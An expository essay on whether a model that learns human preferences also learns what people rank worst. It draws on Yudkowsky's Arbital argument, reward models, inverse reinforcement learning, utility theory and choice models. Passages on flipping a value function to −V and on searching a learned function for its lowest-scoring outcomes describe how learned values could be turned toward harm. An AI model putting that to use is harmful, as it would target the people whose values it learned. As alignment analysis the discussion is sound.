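# Can a model learn what people want without learning what they fear most?

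## What the question means

A system that acts on people's behalf needs some information about what they value. A care robot has to predict that its patient would rather walk again than stay in bed, and a program that drafts letters has to predict which of two drafts its user would rather send. Engineers supply most of this information by collecting human judgements or behaviour and training a model on them. The question is whether a model that learns what people want in this way also learns what they would hate most, and so could serve as a guide to hurting them.

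The question comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI's design should be far from any design that could bring about something worse than everyone dying quickly, and that early systems should therefore not try to learn human values in general. A reader of the entry doubted that anyone could learn what people want without learning what they fear most, because "value is for the most part a relative measure rather than an absolute". To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, you have to compare eating it with not eating it, and to find out whether they value being free of pain, you have to compare that with being in pain. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, starts from much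 the same premise and concludes that better-aligned models may be easier to turn against their makers' values.

The reader has a point about comparison, but it is less clear whether that point applies to the worst outcomes. That depends on what "learn" means and on which comparisons the model sees.

### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparative judgement, such as preferring X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as always belonging to a person or group and always comparing at least two things, unlike a judgement that a single thing is good.

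A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the numbers show only the order of preference, any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, made the numbers more informative by considering choices between gambles. With their kind of utility function, a consistent chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The sizes of the differences between these numbers are then meaningful, as they are for temperatures.

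Take one patient and five outcomes:

| | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full recovery | 10 |
| B | An ordinary day | 8 |
| C | A day of moderate pain | 5 |
| D | Painless death | 0 |
| E | Months of untreated agony, then death | −20 |

The patient and the numbers are fictional. By convention, zero is painless death, so a negative number marks an outcome the patient ranks as worse than death. A positive number does not make an outcome good in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1919 definition under which a thing is bad if it is worse than its absence. By that definition, a day of moderate pain is bad even with a value of 5.

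The table also depends on the patient having a settled view of all five outcomes, which real people often lack. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend. More reflection would sometimes settle the question, but when it would not, there is no answer for a model to learn.

### Reward models

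A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score responses or outcomes. Developers use it to train a second model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the second model towards whatever scores high.

The data used to teach a model what people want consists mostly of pairs of responses. In the standard format that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each record holds a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the one they rejected. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), people find comparing two responses easier than scoring one, and they do it more reliably. The judgements are still rough because annotators work under time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

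To build the network, developers usually take a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers).

What connects scores to judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general treatment of paired comparisons. It gives the chance that a person prefers x to y as

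P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here r(x) is the score of x, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Its S-shaped curve rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this formula the default for reward models that learn from pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have long used the same formula, which they call the binary logit model.

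Suppose the patient's utilities double as Bradley–Terry scores. Then the patient would pick an ordinary day over a day of moderate pain with probability σ(3), about 95%, and full recovery over an ordinary day with probability σ(2), about 88%. Training runs this calculation backwards. It starts from the choices and adjusts the scores until those choices come out as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

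−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all the pairs. A pair that the model has the right way round by three points adds about 0.05 to the sum, while a pair that it has the wrong way round by three points adds about 3.05, so the mistakes do most of the work in moving the scores.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to each of the patient's numbers leaves every probability the same. A reward model therefore has no zero of its own. No particular score means "as bad as death", and a low score on its own does not mean "bad". For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating a reward model as "an absolute measurement device". When developers pool many annotators' judgements into one set of scores, the result also depends on whom they sampled and how they combined the answers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions against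 taking it for a neutral "human preference".

Every comparison has a loser, so in a sense comparison data contain as much about disvalue as about value, but only for the outcomes compared. The loser of B against C is a day of moderate pain. A million comparisons between B and C would fix the gap between them very precisely and contain nothing about E. What a model learns from comparisons therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the training data include the outcomes that someone will later ask the model about. A network might still estimate where E belongs, since the language model inside it was probably trained on a good deal of text about agony. The formula doesn't determine how accurate that estimate is, so one has to test it.

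### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from what people do instead of what they say they prefer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states its basic form. The learner gets a full description of an environment, covering the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each situation. It also gets an agent's policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation, and assumes that this policy is optimal for the agent. The learner must then work out the reward function, meaning the scores for situations and actions that would make the policy optimal.

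Behaviour alone never settles the answer. A reward function that gives everything the same score makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Doubling every reward doesn't change how the agent should act. Even apart from these cases, two quite different reward functions can both make the observed behaviour optimal. If the patient always has a treatment available that leads to full recovery, and always takes it, that behaviour is equally consistent with a utility of −20 for E and a utility of 9.

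Researchers call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward function and, if not, which others would fit equally well. Often several fit, but this is often harmless because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, they may all lead to the same outcome in a given application. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a framework on this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They compare sources of data by what each leaves undetermined and ask whether that matters for the task. The values −20 and 9 are interchangeable for a program that only has to keep picking the recovery treatment, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what would be worst for the patient.

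### Four things "learn" can mean

So a model can know enough for one use and far too little for another. Four uses matter here:

- **Choosing:** the system picks the best option among those available.
- **Ordering:** the system ranks all outcomes from best to worst.
- **Measuring:** the system knows how far apart the outcomes are.
- **Finding the worst:** someone can use the system to locate or describe the outcome at the very bottom.

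A system can choose the best option without being able to rank the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has to pick one of five objects, A to E, and knows that she prefers A to the others. She does not need to decide how B, C, D and E compare. Similarly, a hospital planning program might choose among five outcomes for a patient, having learned only that full recovery is better than the other four. It chooses perfectly as long as full recovery is available. But it cannot determine whether painless death is better or worse than months of agony, how large the difference between them is, or which of the five outcomes is worst.

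However, the program in this case can choose well only when full recovery is on the menu. To choose well from every possible menu, it would have to choose correctly between every pair of outcomes, including D and E, and a system that can do that has learned the whole order. A system can therefore choose well without knowing the whole order only while it faces a limited range of choices.

Suppose the patient can either have an operation that brings full recovery nine times in ten and otherwise leads to months of agony, or skip it and have a day of moderate pain. With the utilities in the table, the operation is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 and skipping it is worth 5, so the patient should have the operation. If E, the months of agony, were worth −200 instead of −20, the order of the five outcomes would be the same, but the operation would be worth −11 and the patient should refuse it.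 A program that knew only the order of the outcomes, and not their utilities, could not tell whether the patient should have the operation.

Finding the worst outcome differs from the other abilities. Any system that can order a list of five outcomes can find the worst one on it. Without a list, someone would have to generate candidate outcomes, have the model score them and keep the lowest. The search would end at whatever the model scores lowest, which is the patient's worst outcome only if the scores are still accurate for outcomes that bad. A system can also have this ability and almost no others. A program whose only instruction is never to let E happen can identify the worst outcome without any information about how A, B, C and D compare. Finding the worst outcome is the use that worries people, and a system could become able to do it through either very complete knowledge of values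 or one badly chosen instruction.

### Fear and disvalue

"What people fear most" is ambiguous too. It can mean what frightens people most or the outcomes they rank worst, at the low end of the scale. The question is about the low end, which can differ from what frightens people. The patient may be terrified of the needle that leads to full recovery and hardly ever think about E.

In surveys, the most common fears can be very different from the outcomes people most want to avoid. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 33.7% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of public speaking, 28.6% of dying and 25.0% of murder by someone they know. Presumably very few of them would rather be murdered by an acquaintance than give a speech. *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (Paul, 2026) reported that in the following year's survey,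 61.1% were afraid of corrupt government officials and 51.8% of a loved one becoming gravely ill. These figures measure how many people fear something, which probably depends a lot on how likely it seems, but not how bad each person thinks it would be.

The wording of the question can change the result. In 2010, Karen Dwyer and Marlina Davidson surveyed 815 students at an American university. More of the students feared public speaking than feared death, but death was most often chosen as the top fear. *More university students in the U.S. fear public speaking than fear death* (2012), a blog post about the study, explains that the two results came from different survey questions.

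Fear also changes what people do, which matters for any system that learns from behaviour. *Risk as feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and colleagues, 2001) draws on clinical and physiological research to argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* recounts how, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was more likely to kill them, and fatal highway crashes increased. A system that assumed those travellers' choices reflected their preferences would conclude that they much preferred a long drive to a flight. But if asked calmly which trip was safer, many of them might well have picked the flight.

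Some of this fear may not be an error. People react more strongly to an event that kills 100 people at once than to one that kills 10 a year for ten years, and many researchers call that a bias because the totals match. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* offers another explanation, which is that the sudden event may be worse because of how population losses add up over time. Fear is therefore some evidence about what people rank lowest, but a system that learned only from fear would get a good part of the ranking wrong.

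## Utility scales: what a complete ranking says about its worst end

Suppose the patient does have a settled view of all five outcomes, and a system has learned it perfectly, so the system has the patient's utility function. The most direct argument that it must also know the worst outcome is that a function that ranks every outcome ranks the worst one too. How much this proves depends on what a utility function contains and how anyone obtains one.

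### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a person's preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on those preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, likes Z at least as much as X.
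- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** someone who likes Y at least as much as X still does so after the same chance of some third outcome enters both options.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. They also proved that u is almost unique. Any other function that works has the form

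a × u + b

where a is a positive number and b is any number at all.

For example, multiplying the patient's utilities by 3 and adding 100 gives 130 for full recovery, 124 for an ordinary day, 115 for a day of moderate pain, 100 for painless death and 40 for months of agony. The patient's choices stay the same, but none of the utilities is negative. Like a reward model's scores, utility therefore has no natural zero. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, does not count the zero point among the "real" facts about a person's utilities. Two people with identical preferences might feel differently about their options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one person's options range "from living hell to a dream come true" and the other's "from bad to quite bad".

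Rescaling cannot change the ratio between two gaps in utility. In the original numbers, months of agony are 28 points below an ordinary day and full recovery is 2 points above it, a ratio of 14. In the new numbers, the gaps are 84 and 6, and the ratio is still 14. So a utility function does show how bad the agony is, but only relative to other outcomes.

Multiplying by a negative number, however, reverses the ranking. The function −u gives full recovery −10 and months of agony 20. Its expected value for any lottery is the negative of the original, so it ranks lower whichever lottery the patient prefers. It is a valid utility function for an imaginary person who disagrees with the patient about everything, and anyone who has one function can write down the other. This is why Yudkowsky, on Arbital, regards an AI that maximises the true human value function V as close to one that maximises −V.

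### The standard gamble

The proof of the theorem also provides a way to measure utility. The person's best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, there is a lottery between the best and the worst that the person finds exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in that lottery.

Health researchers call this the standard gamble. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerned people with a type of brain tumour, offered a choice between living in some state of health for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble would restore perfect health with probability p and otherwise bring immediate death. The researchers preferred this to asking people how many days of life they would trade away, because seizures are short and intermittent, and risk seemed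 easier to think about.

*What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* describes such an interview. The interviewer might offer a choice between a good breast reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the participant takes the gamble, the interviewer lowers the 95% to 90%, and keeps lowering it until she prefers the certain outcome. The interviewer practised the method with each participant, using blindness as the example, and then asked about seven intermediate outcomes, with the participant's own best and worst outcomes at the two ends.

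Here is what the fictional patient would answer if the bad end of the gamble were months of agony, and if it were painless death:

| | Outcome | Utility with agony as the bad end | Utility with death as the bad end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full recovery | 1 | 1 |
| B | An ordinary day | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| C | A day of moderate pain | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| D | Painless death | 0.67 | 0 |
| E | Months of untreated agony, then death | 0 | no answer |

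The method cannot assign E a value when death is the bad outcome in the gamble. The patient would rather die at once than go through E, so they prefer every gamble between recovery and death to E, and no odds make them indifferent. The interviewer has measured B and C perfectly but has learned nothing about E except that it is worse than death.

To place E on the scale, the interviewer could instead offer a choice between certain painless death and a gamble between full recovery and E. The patient would be indifferent at a two-thirds chance of recovery. But the question now includes E, and any way of measuring an outcome worse than death requires describing that outcome to somebody. The interviewer therefore has to supply the bottom of such a scale at the start. If nobody had thought to include E, painless death would have been the worst outcome on the scale.

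### The completeness argument

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital is about systems that aim much higher than five outcomes. If an AI's goal contains all the information needed to identify V, he reasons, it also contains all the information needed to identify the minima of V. He applies this even to an AI that has not learned V yet but has the goal of learning all human values. Step by step, the argument is:

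1. A full utility function ranks every outcome.
2. A full ranking has a bottom.
3. So whatever contains the full utility function contains the bottom.

For the patient's five outcomes this is plainly right. It is less clear that it applies to real people and real models.

People may not rank every outcome, as with the woman who could not compare the deaths of two acquaintances with the death of a friend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think rationality does not require a complete ranking. A popular way to represent someone with an incomplete ranking is to use a set of utility functions, one for each consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons.

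Suppose our patient cannot compare E, months of agony, with a sixth outcome, F, spending years fully conscious but unable to move or speak. Some functions in the set then put E at the bottom and others put F there, so the ranking has no single worst outcome. But if every function in the set puts both below death, someone looking for a terrible outcome can still find two. Gaps in the ranking would hide the low end only if the patient also could not compare E and F with death or with moderate pain, and most people probably can.

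People also have no preferences about outcomes they have never thought of. The theorem assumes a given set of outcomes, and decision theorists have only recently begun to study unawareness, where the decision-maker's set is missing some possible outcomes. The worst thing that could happen to the patient may be something no one has thought of, in which case even a perfect copy of the patient's present ranking would leave it out.

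A trained network gives a number to any input, so it ranks every outcome, and on any finite list its ranking has a bottom. But the numbers may be wrong where the training data have poor coverage. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the learner sees only the behaviour of an optimal agent, the rewards in situations the agent never enters can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there. If the learner then has to work in an environment where very different situations can arise, the rewards it has learned depend mostly on its inductive bias, meaning the way it tends to generalise beyond its data. So the argument shows that the true function contains the true bottom, but a model fitted to part of that function may rank the wrong outcome last.

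A ranking of infinitely many outcomes may have no worst outcome. If each extra day of agony lowers utility by one point, there is no worst number of days. This can happen even if utilities never go below −20. For example, a series of outcomes worth −10, −15, −17.5 and so on, each halving the distance to −20, keeps getting worse but never reaches −20.

Health economists rate states of health on a scale that stops at 1, full health, but has no lower limit in theory, as *The QALY is ableist* points out. A few very low answers can then dominate an average, so researchers usually cut the scale off at −1, a limit the article calls rather arbitrary.

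Decision theorists have their own reasons to want a limit on utility. A gamble might offer a one-half chance of an outcome worth −2, a one-quarter chance of −4, a one-eighth chance of −8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds −1 to the expected utility, so the total is minus infinity, and any option with the slightest chance of leading to this gamble is also infinitely bad. The statistician Leonard Savage extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to cases without given probabilities. Buchak notes that he had to bound utility before he could allow actions with infinitely many possible outcomes.

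A missing minimum only slightly weakens the completeness argument, however. For almost any outcome, someone can still use the function to find a worse one. If they followed the function downwards, they would never reach a worst outcome, but they could get as close to the bottom of the scale as they liked.

### Finding the bottom of a known function

The completeness argument is about what information a system contains. Extracting that information can be a separate problem, and it can be much harder at one end of a function than at the other.

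A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. You can picture it as a single hill. Walking uphill from anywhere leads to the top, but walking downhill from different places can lead to different points on the edge of the map, and you would have to compare their heights to find the lowest.

Suppose a company has 60 departments, each of which can start work at any time between 7 and 11 in the morning. The staff care only about how closely their starting times match those of the departments they work with. A schedule's score is minus the sum of the squared differences in starting times, in hours, between each pair of departments that work together. This function is concave, and it reaches its maximum of 0 when everyone starts at the same time.

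The minimum is harder to find. In the worst schedule, every department starts at either 7 or 11, and as many as possible of the pairs that work together start four hours apart. There are 2^60 ways to assign the two times, or about a billion billion. Finding the worst one is known as the maximum cut problem. It is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Good software can solve it for 60 departments, but no known method stays fast on every network as the number of departments grows.

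The difficulty of finding the worst schedule is not a reliable safeguard. If each department tossed a coin to choose between 7 and 11, on average half of the pairs that work together would end up four hours apart, so the schedule would on average be at least half as bad as the worst one possible. Someone who wants to do harm rarely needs the very worst outcome. The worst schedule also isn't inherently harder to find than the best. If the staff liked working different hours from each other, the formula would lose its minus sign, and the worst schedule would be trivial to find and the best one hard.

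### The comparative argument

The commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital entry who gave the cheeseburger example came to a similar conclusion without assuming that the system had learned everything. The reasoning seems to be that if all evidence about value is comparative, every comparison reveals as much about the worse thing as about the better one, so a learner gets information about value and disvalue "in equal supply".

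Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an outcome's utility has meaning only in relation to the utilities of other outcomes. A complete ranking therefore identifies the worst outcome, but only among those compared. Adding gambles to the comparisons does not change that.

A system could learn all of the patient's preferences among A, B and C, including every gamble among them, without learning how bad the patient considers months of agony. If it scores A at 10 and B at 8, those preferences fix C at exactly 5, but they are compatible with a score of 4, −20 or −2,000,000 for the agony. In the commenter's examples, comparing a cheeseburger with no cheeseburger involves nothing very bad, but comparing pain with its absence does give some information about pain, at least pain of the kind compared.

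Even a question that mentions E can be useless for this purpose. Suppose someone asks the patient to choose between these two gambles:

- a 99% chance of full recovery and a 1% chance of months of agony
- a 99% chance of an ordinary day and a 1% chance of months of agony

By the Independence condition, the 1% chance of agony shared by both options cannot affect the choice, so the patient's answer shows only that they prefer full recovery to an ordinary day. If every question in a data set gives both options the same chance of agony, the answers contain no information about how bad agony is.

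The commenter would be right if the comparisons covered everything. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons between all possible courses of events, long and short, determine the reward of everything that can happen, provided people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The errors help because people make more of them when two options are close, so the error rate shows how close the options are. Choices without errors would reveal only the order. But if the comparisons cover only courses of events that begin from certain starting points, they don't constrain the reward of anything that cannot happen from there.

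A real system would also generalise. If it had learned that less pain is better than more, it would probably rank months of agony below a day of moderate pain without seeing the two compared. How far below is harder to guess. The patient's utilities drop by three points between an ordinary day and a day of moderate pain. A system that subtracted three points for each day would put ninety such days at 8 − 270 = −262, whereas the patient gives months of much worse pain a −20. Real people's utilities may well fall faster than this straight-line estimate instead of more slowly, and comparisons between pleasant outcomes would not show which.

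### The argument from risk

So a system could learn a good deal about what people want and very little about what they would hate most. According to the argument from risk, such a system often could not make good decisions for them.

Suppose a treatment has the same odds as the operation described earlier, nine in ten for full recovery and one in ten for months of agony, so its value to the patient is 7. The alternative is an ordinary day, worth 8, so the patient refuses the treatment. Suppose a model has all the patient's utilities right except that it scores months of agony at 0, the same as painless death. Yudkowsky's suggestion on Arbital of giving death and everything worse the same label would have this effect. The model values the treatment at 9 and accepts it.

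The patient should accept the treatment only if the chance of agony is below

(u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(E))

The top of this fraction is what the patient stands to gain, and the bottom is the full distance from the best outcome to the worst. The tolerable chance therefore depends heavily on the score for E:

| Score for months of agony | Tolerable chance of it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| −20 (the patient's own) | 1 in 15 |
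| −200 | 1 in 105 |
| −2,000 | 1 in 1,005 |

All four versions rank the five outcomes the same way, except that the first ties agony with death. Order alone is not enough to determine a choice, even when the stakes are trivial. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 60%. Someone with utilities of 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting wet should take the umbrella. Someone with utilities of 8, 4 and 2 has the same ranking but should leave it at home.

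The argument from risk gives a good reason to collect some information about how bad the worst outcome is, but an exact number isn't always necessary. When the chance of agony is one in ten, the patient should refuse the treatment if E is worth less than −10. A system with only this information would choose correctly. It would need the exact value of E only if it had to get every possible gamble right.

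Scoring E too high can also do more harm than scoring it too low. A model that scores E at −2,000 turns down a treatment with a 1% chance of agony, which is really worth 9.7 to the patient, and so loses 1.7 points. This kind of error can never lose more than 2 points, because a patient who refuses treatment still has an ordinary day, which is only 2 points below full recovery, the best outcome. A model that scores E at 0 accepts a treatment with almost a 20% chance of agony, which is really worth only about 4, and so loses nearly 4 points. If the patient's true utility for E were −200, that same treatment would be worth about −32, and the loss would be about 40. So when there is a safe alternative, a system that has to guess E's utility should guess low.

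Some people are also more cautious than expected utility theory allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Buchak's rival theory, in which a "risk function" represents how willing someone is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad. The value of a gamble between two outcomes is the utility of the worse one, plus the gap between their utilities multiplied by the risk function of the better one's probability. If the patient's risk function squares the probability, the original treatment is worth −20 + 0.81 × 30 = 4.3 instead of 7, and the tolerable chance of agony falls from 6.7% to 3.4%. A system advising this patient would need the risk function as well as the utility of E.

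A patient so cautious that they would not accept even a tiny chance of agony violates Continuity, and no ordinary utility for E, however low, can represent that preference. Many people feel this way about dying and say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

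Bartha and DesRoches defend a theory that does allow such preferences, to make the precautionary principle exact. It ranks options first by how well they avoid catastrophe and uses other values only to break ties. A system following this rule would not need to know how bad E was, but it would have to recognise E. Its advice could also be very strange, because nearly every option carries some chance of disaster, including leaving an illness untreated. For example, the system would give up a full recovery to lower the chance of agony by one in a billion.

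## Choosing the best and choosing the worst

People waver between options, so models of their choices, such as the Bradley–Terry model, give probabilities. Reversing a model that predicts how often a person will pick each option as the best does not reliably predict how often they will pick each as the worst. For the best-known rule of choice, the reversed predictions are slightly wrong. In experiments, reversing the model has worked almost perfectly in some cases and failed badly in others, depending on the options and on how the researchers asked.

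### Luce's choice rule

The psychologist Duncan Luce published the rule in 1959. Each option has a positive weight v, and the chance that a person picks x as the best thing on a menu is

P(x is best) = v(x) / (total weight of everything on the menu)

On a menu of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with v(x) = exp(r(x)).

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen never depends on what else is available. Suppose a café serves cake, pie and jelly, and a customer's weights for them are 6, 3 and 1. The customer picks cake 60% of the time, pie 30% and jelly 10%. If the cake runs out, the customer picks pie 75% of the time and jelly 25%. Either way, the customer picks pie three times as often as jelly.

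To find out how often jelly is the worst, you could ask the customer to rank the desserts from the best down. The customer picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two, and whatever is left is the worst. Jelly can end up last in two ways:

- cake, pie, jelly: 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.450
- pie, cake, jelly: 0.3 × 6/7 = 0.257

So jelly is the worst with probability 0.707.

You could also ask directly for the worst dessert and assume that the answers follow Luce's rule with weights of their own. The natural choice is the reciprocals, 1/6, 1/3 and 1, so that the least attractive dessert has the largest weight. Jelly is then the worst with probability 1 / (1/6 + 1/3 + 1) = 0.667. The two methods disagree about every dessert:

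| | Chance of being worst, ranking from the best down | Chance of being worst, reciprocal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Pie | 0.217 | 0.222 |
| Jelly | 0.707 | 0.667 |

Different weights for the worst choices wouldn't help, because only the reciprocals agree with the customer's choices between two desserts. The customer prefers cake to pie two times in three, so when choosing the worse of them, the customer must pick pie two times in three. The reciprocals give the same probability, (1/3) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 2/3.

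When there are only two options, choosing the worst also identifies the best. A reward model trained on pairs therefore doesn't need separate rules for the two choices.

### The impossibility theorem

The gap in the table is an example of a theorem that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak published in 1960, extending a result of Luce's. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, presents it as a clash between three assumptions:

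- Choices and rankings come from the same preferences, so the chance of picking cake as the best equals the chance of ranking it first.
- People rank by making a series of independent choices, first from the whole set and then from what is left.
- The direction of ranking makes no difference, so "cake, pie, jelly" from the best down is as likely as "jelly, pie, cake" from the worst up.

Although each assumption seems harmless, a person who satisfies all three must be completely indifferent, picking each of three options as the best a third of the time and as the worst a third of the time.

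The proof is short. The first two assumptions imply that best choices follow Luce's rule and that worst choices follow it too. The choices between pairs then force the worst-choice weights to be reciprocals. Finally, setting the probability of a ranking equal to the probability of the same ranking made in the other direction gives, after some algebra,

v(middle)² = v(first) × v(last)

This has to be true of every possible ranking, so each dessert has to pass the test when it is in the middle. None does, because the two sides are 9 and 6 for pie, 1 and 18 for jelly, and 36 and 3 for cake. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would pass with the second dessert in the middle but fail with either of the others there. Only equal weights pass all three tests.

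de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, reach the same equation from an identity that doesn't depend on Luce's rule. It applies to anyone who has some strict ranking in mind at each moment, even if the ranking keeps changing:

P(x is worst of three) = 1 − P(x beats y) − P(x beats z) + P(x beats both)

An option is the worst if it beats neither y nor z. Subtracting its chance of beating y and its chance of beating z double-counts the cases where it beats both, so the last term adds them back once. For jelly this gives 1 − 1/4 − 1/7 + 1/10 = 0.707, as before.

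de Palma and Kilani prove a version for any number of options, and it bears directly on whether you can learn what people want without learning what they want least. Someone who knew how often a person picks each option as the best, from every possible menu, could calculate how often that person would pick each as the worst. However, "every possible menu" is a lot to ask. The calculation for jelly uses the customer's choices between jelly and pie alone, which a café that always has cake would never see.

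The problem is much worse for terrible outcomes. Suppose again that the patient's utilities are also Bradley–Terry scores. Offered all five outcomes, the patient would pick painless death as the best about once in 25,000 times and months of agony about once in 12 trillion times. From those choices, we could learn clearly how the patient compares full recovery with an ordinary day, but almost nothing about whether agony is worse than death. If we instead asked the patient just once for the worst of the five, the answer would almost certainly be months of agony.

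### Why the rule is lopsided

It isn't obvious why the direction of ranking should matter for a rule about picking the best. Yellott explains this with an older theory by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In that theory, each option has a fixed value, random noise raises or lowers it each time a person chooses, and the person picks the option with the highest result.

Luce's rule corresponds to noise with a double exponential distribution, which is asymmetric: large upward surprises are more common than large downward ones. A poor option is therefore more likely to come out best than a good option is to come out worst. For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 convert to evenly spaced scores. The bottom option comes out best with probability 0.143, but the top option comes out worst with probability only 0.105 when the ranking is built from the best down.

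The problem disappears if the noise is symmetric, as it is in the normal distribution Thurstone used. Yellott proved that every model of this type with symmetric noise is reversible, meaning that it gives a ranking the same probability whether the ranking is built from best to worst or from worst to best, however many options there are. Among the familiar distributions, only symmetric ones are reversible with three or more options. Yellott also found some unusual asymmetric distributions that are reversible up to a certain number of options, but no asymmetric distribution is reversible for every number.

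The theorem is therefore not evidence that people treat the best and the worst differently. It follows from the lopsided noise in Luce's rule, and comparisons of pairs can't be used to tell whether real noise is lopsided in the same way. Noise affects a choice between two options only through the difference between their noise terms, and the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. So a model in which best choices follow Luce's rule makes the same predictions for every pair as one in which worst choices do.

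The gap is also small. Yellott found by computer search that with three options, a ranking's probabilities in the two directions never differ by more than 0.05, which he considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. Even if you knew the customer's weights exactly, you would need around a thousand answers to the same question to tell jelly's 0.707 from 0.667 with reasonable confidence. So Luce's rule would not explain a large difference between people's best and worst choices.

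### Best–worst scaling

Many researchers now use best–worst scaling, in which a person sees a small set of options and picks the best and the worst. With three options, these choices give the whole ranking, and with four, only the order of the middle two is unknown. According to de Palma and Kilani, the psychologist Tony Marley worked out the first theory in 1968, and Jordan Louviere independently saw the practical use of such experiments. They say there are now more than six hundred papers on the method, in fields such as health, marketing and transport.

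Most software for analysing the answers assumes that worst choices mirror best ones. It multiplies the Luce probability of the best choice by the probability of the worst choice among the remaining options, which it calculates from the same scores with their signs reversed. With three options, this agrees exactly with ranking from the best down, because only two options remain after the best is removed, but with four or more the asymmetry between best and worst returns.

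Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable*, tested whether people's choices of the best option mirror their choices of the worst. Participants judged the areas of shapes in one experiment and mobile phones in another, picking the best option, the worst, or both. People preferred the same options whichever task they were given. Options they often picked as the best were rarely picked as the worst, both within and between participants. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of choice are opposite ends of a single dimension.

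They also used response times, which can distinguish between mental processes that lead to the same choices. Brown, one of the team, explains the model in a talk, *The best of both worlds*. Choosing the best option is modeled as a race in which evidence for each option builds up at its own speed, and the person picks the first option to reach a threshold. In an example with four rectangles, the speeds ran from 1.1 for the smallest (6,050 pixels) to 2.1 for the largest (8,107 pixels). The mirror hypothesis is that a second race decides the worst, with each option's speed replaced by its reciprocal. The smallest rectangle would then have a speed of 0.91 in the race for the worst, and the largest 0.48. The response times supported this hypothesis. In the best-fitting version, both races ran at the same time. The framework also worked for choices between dermatologists.

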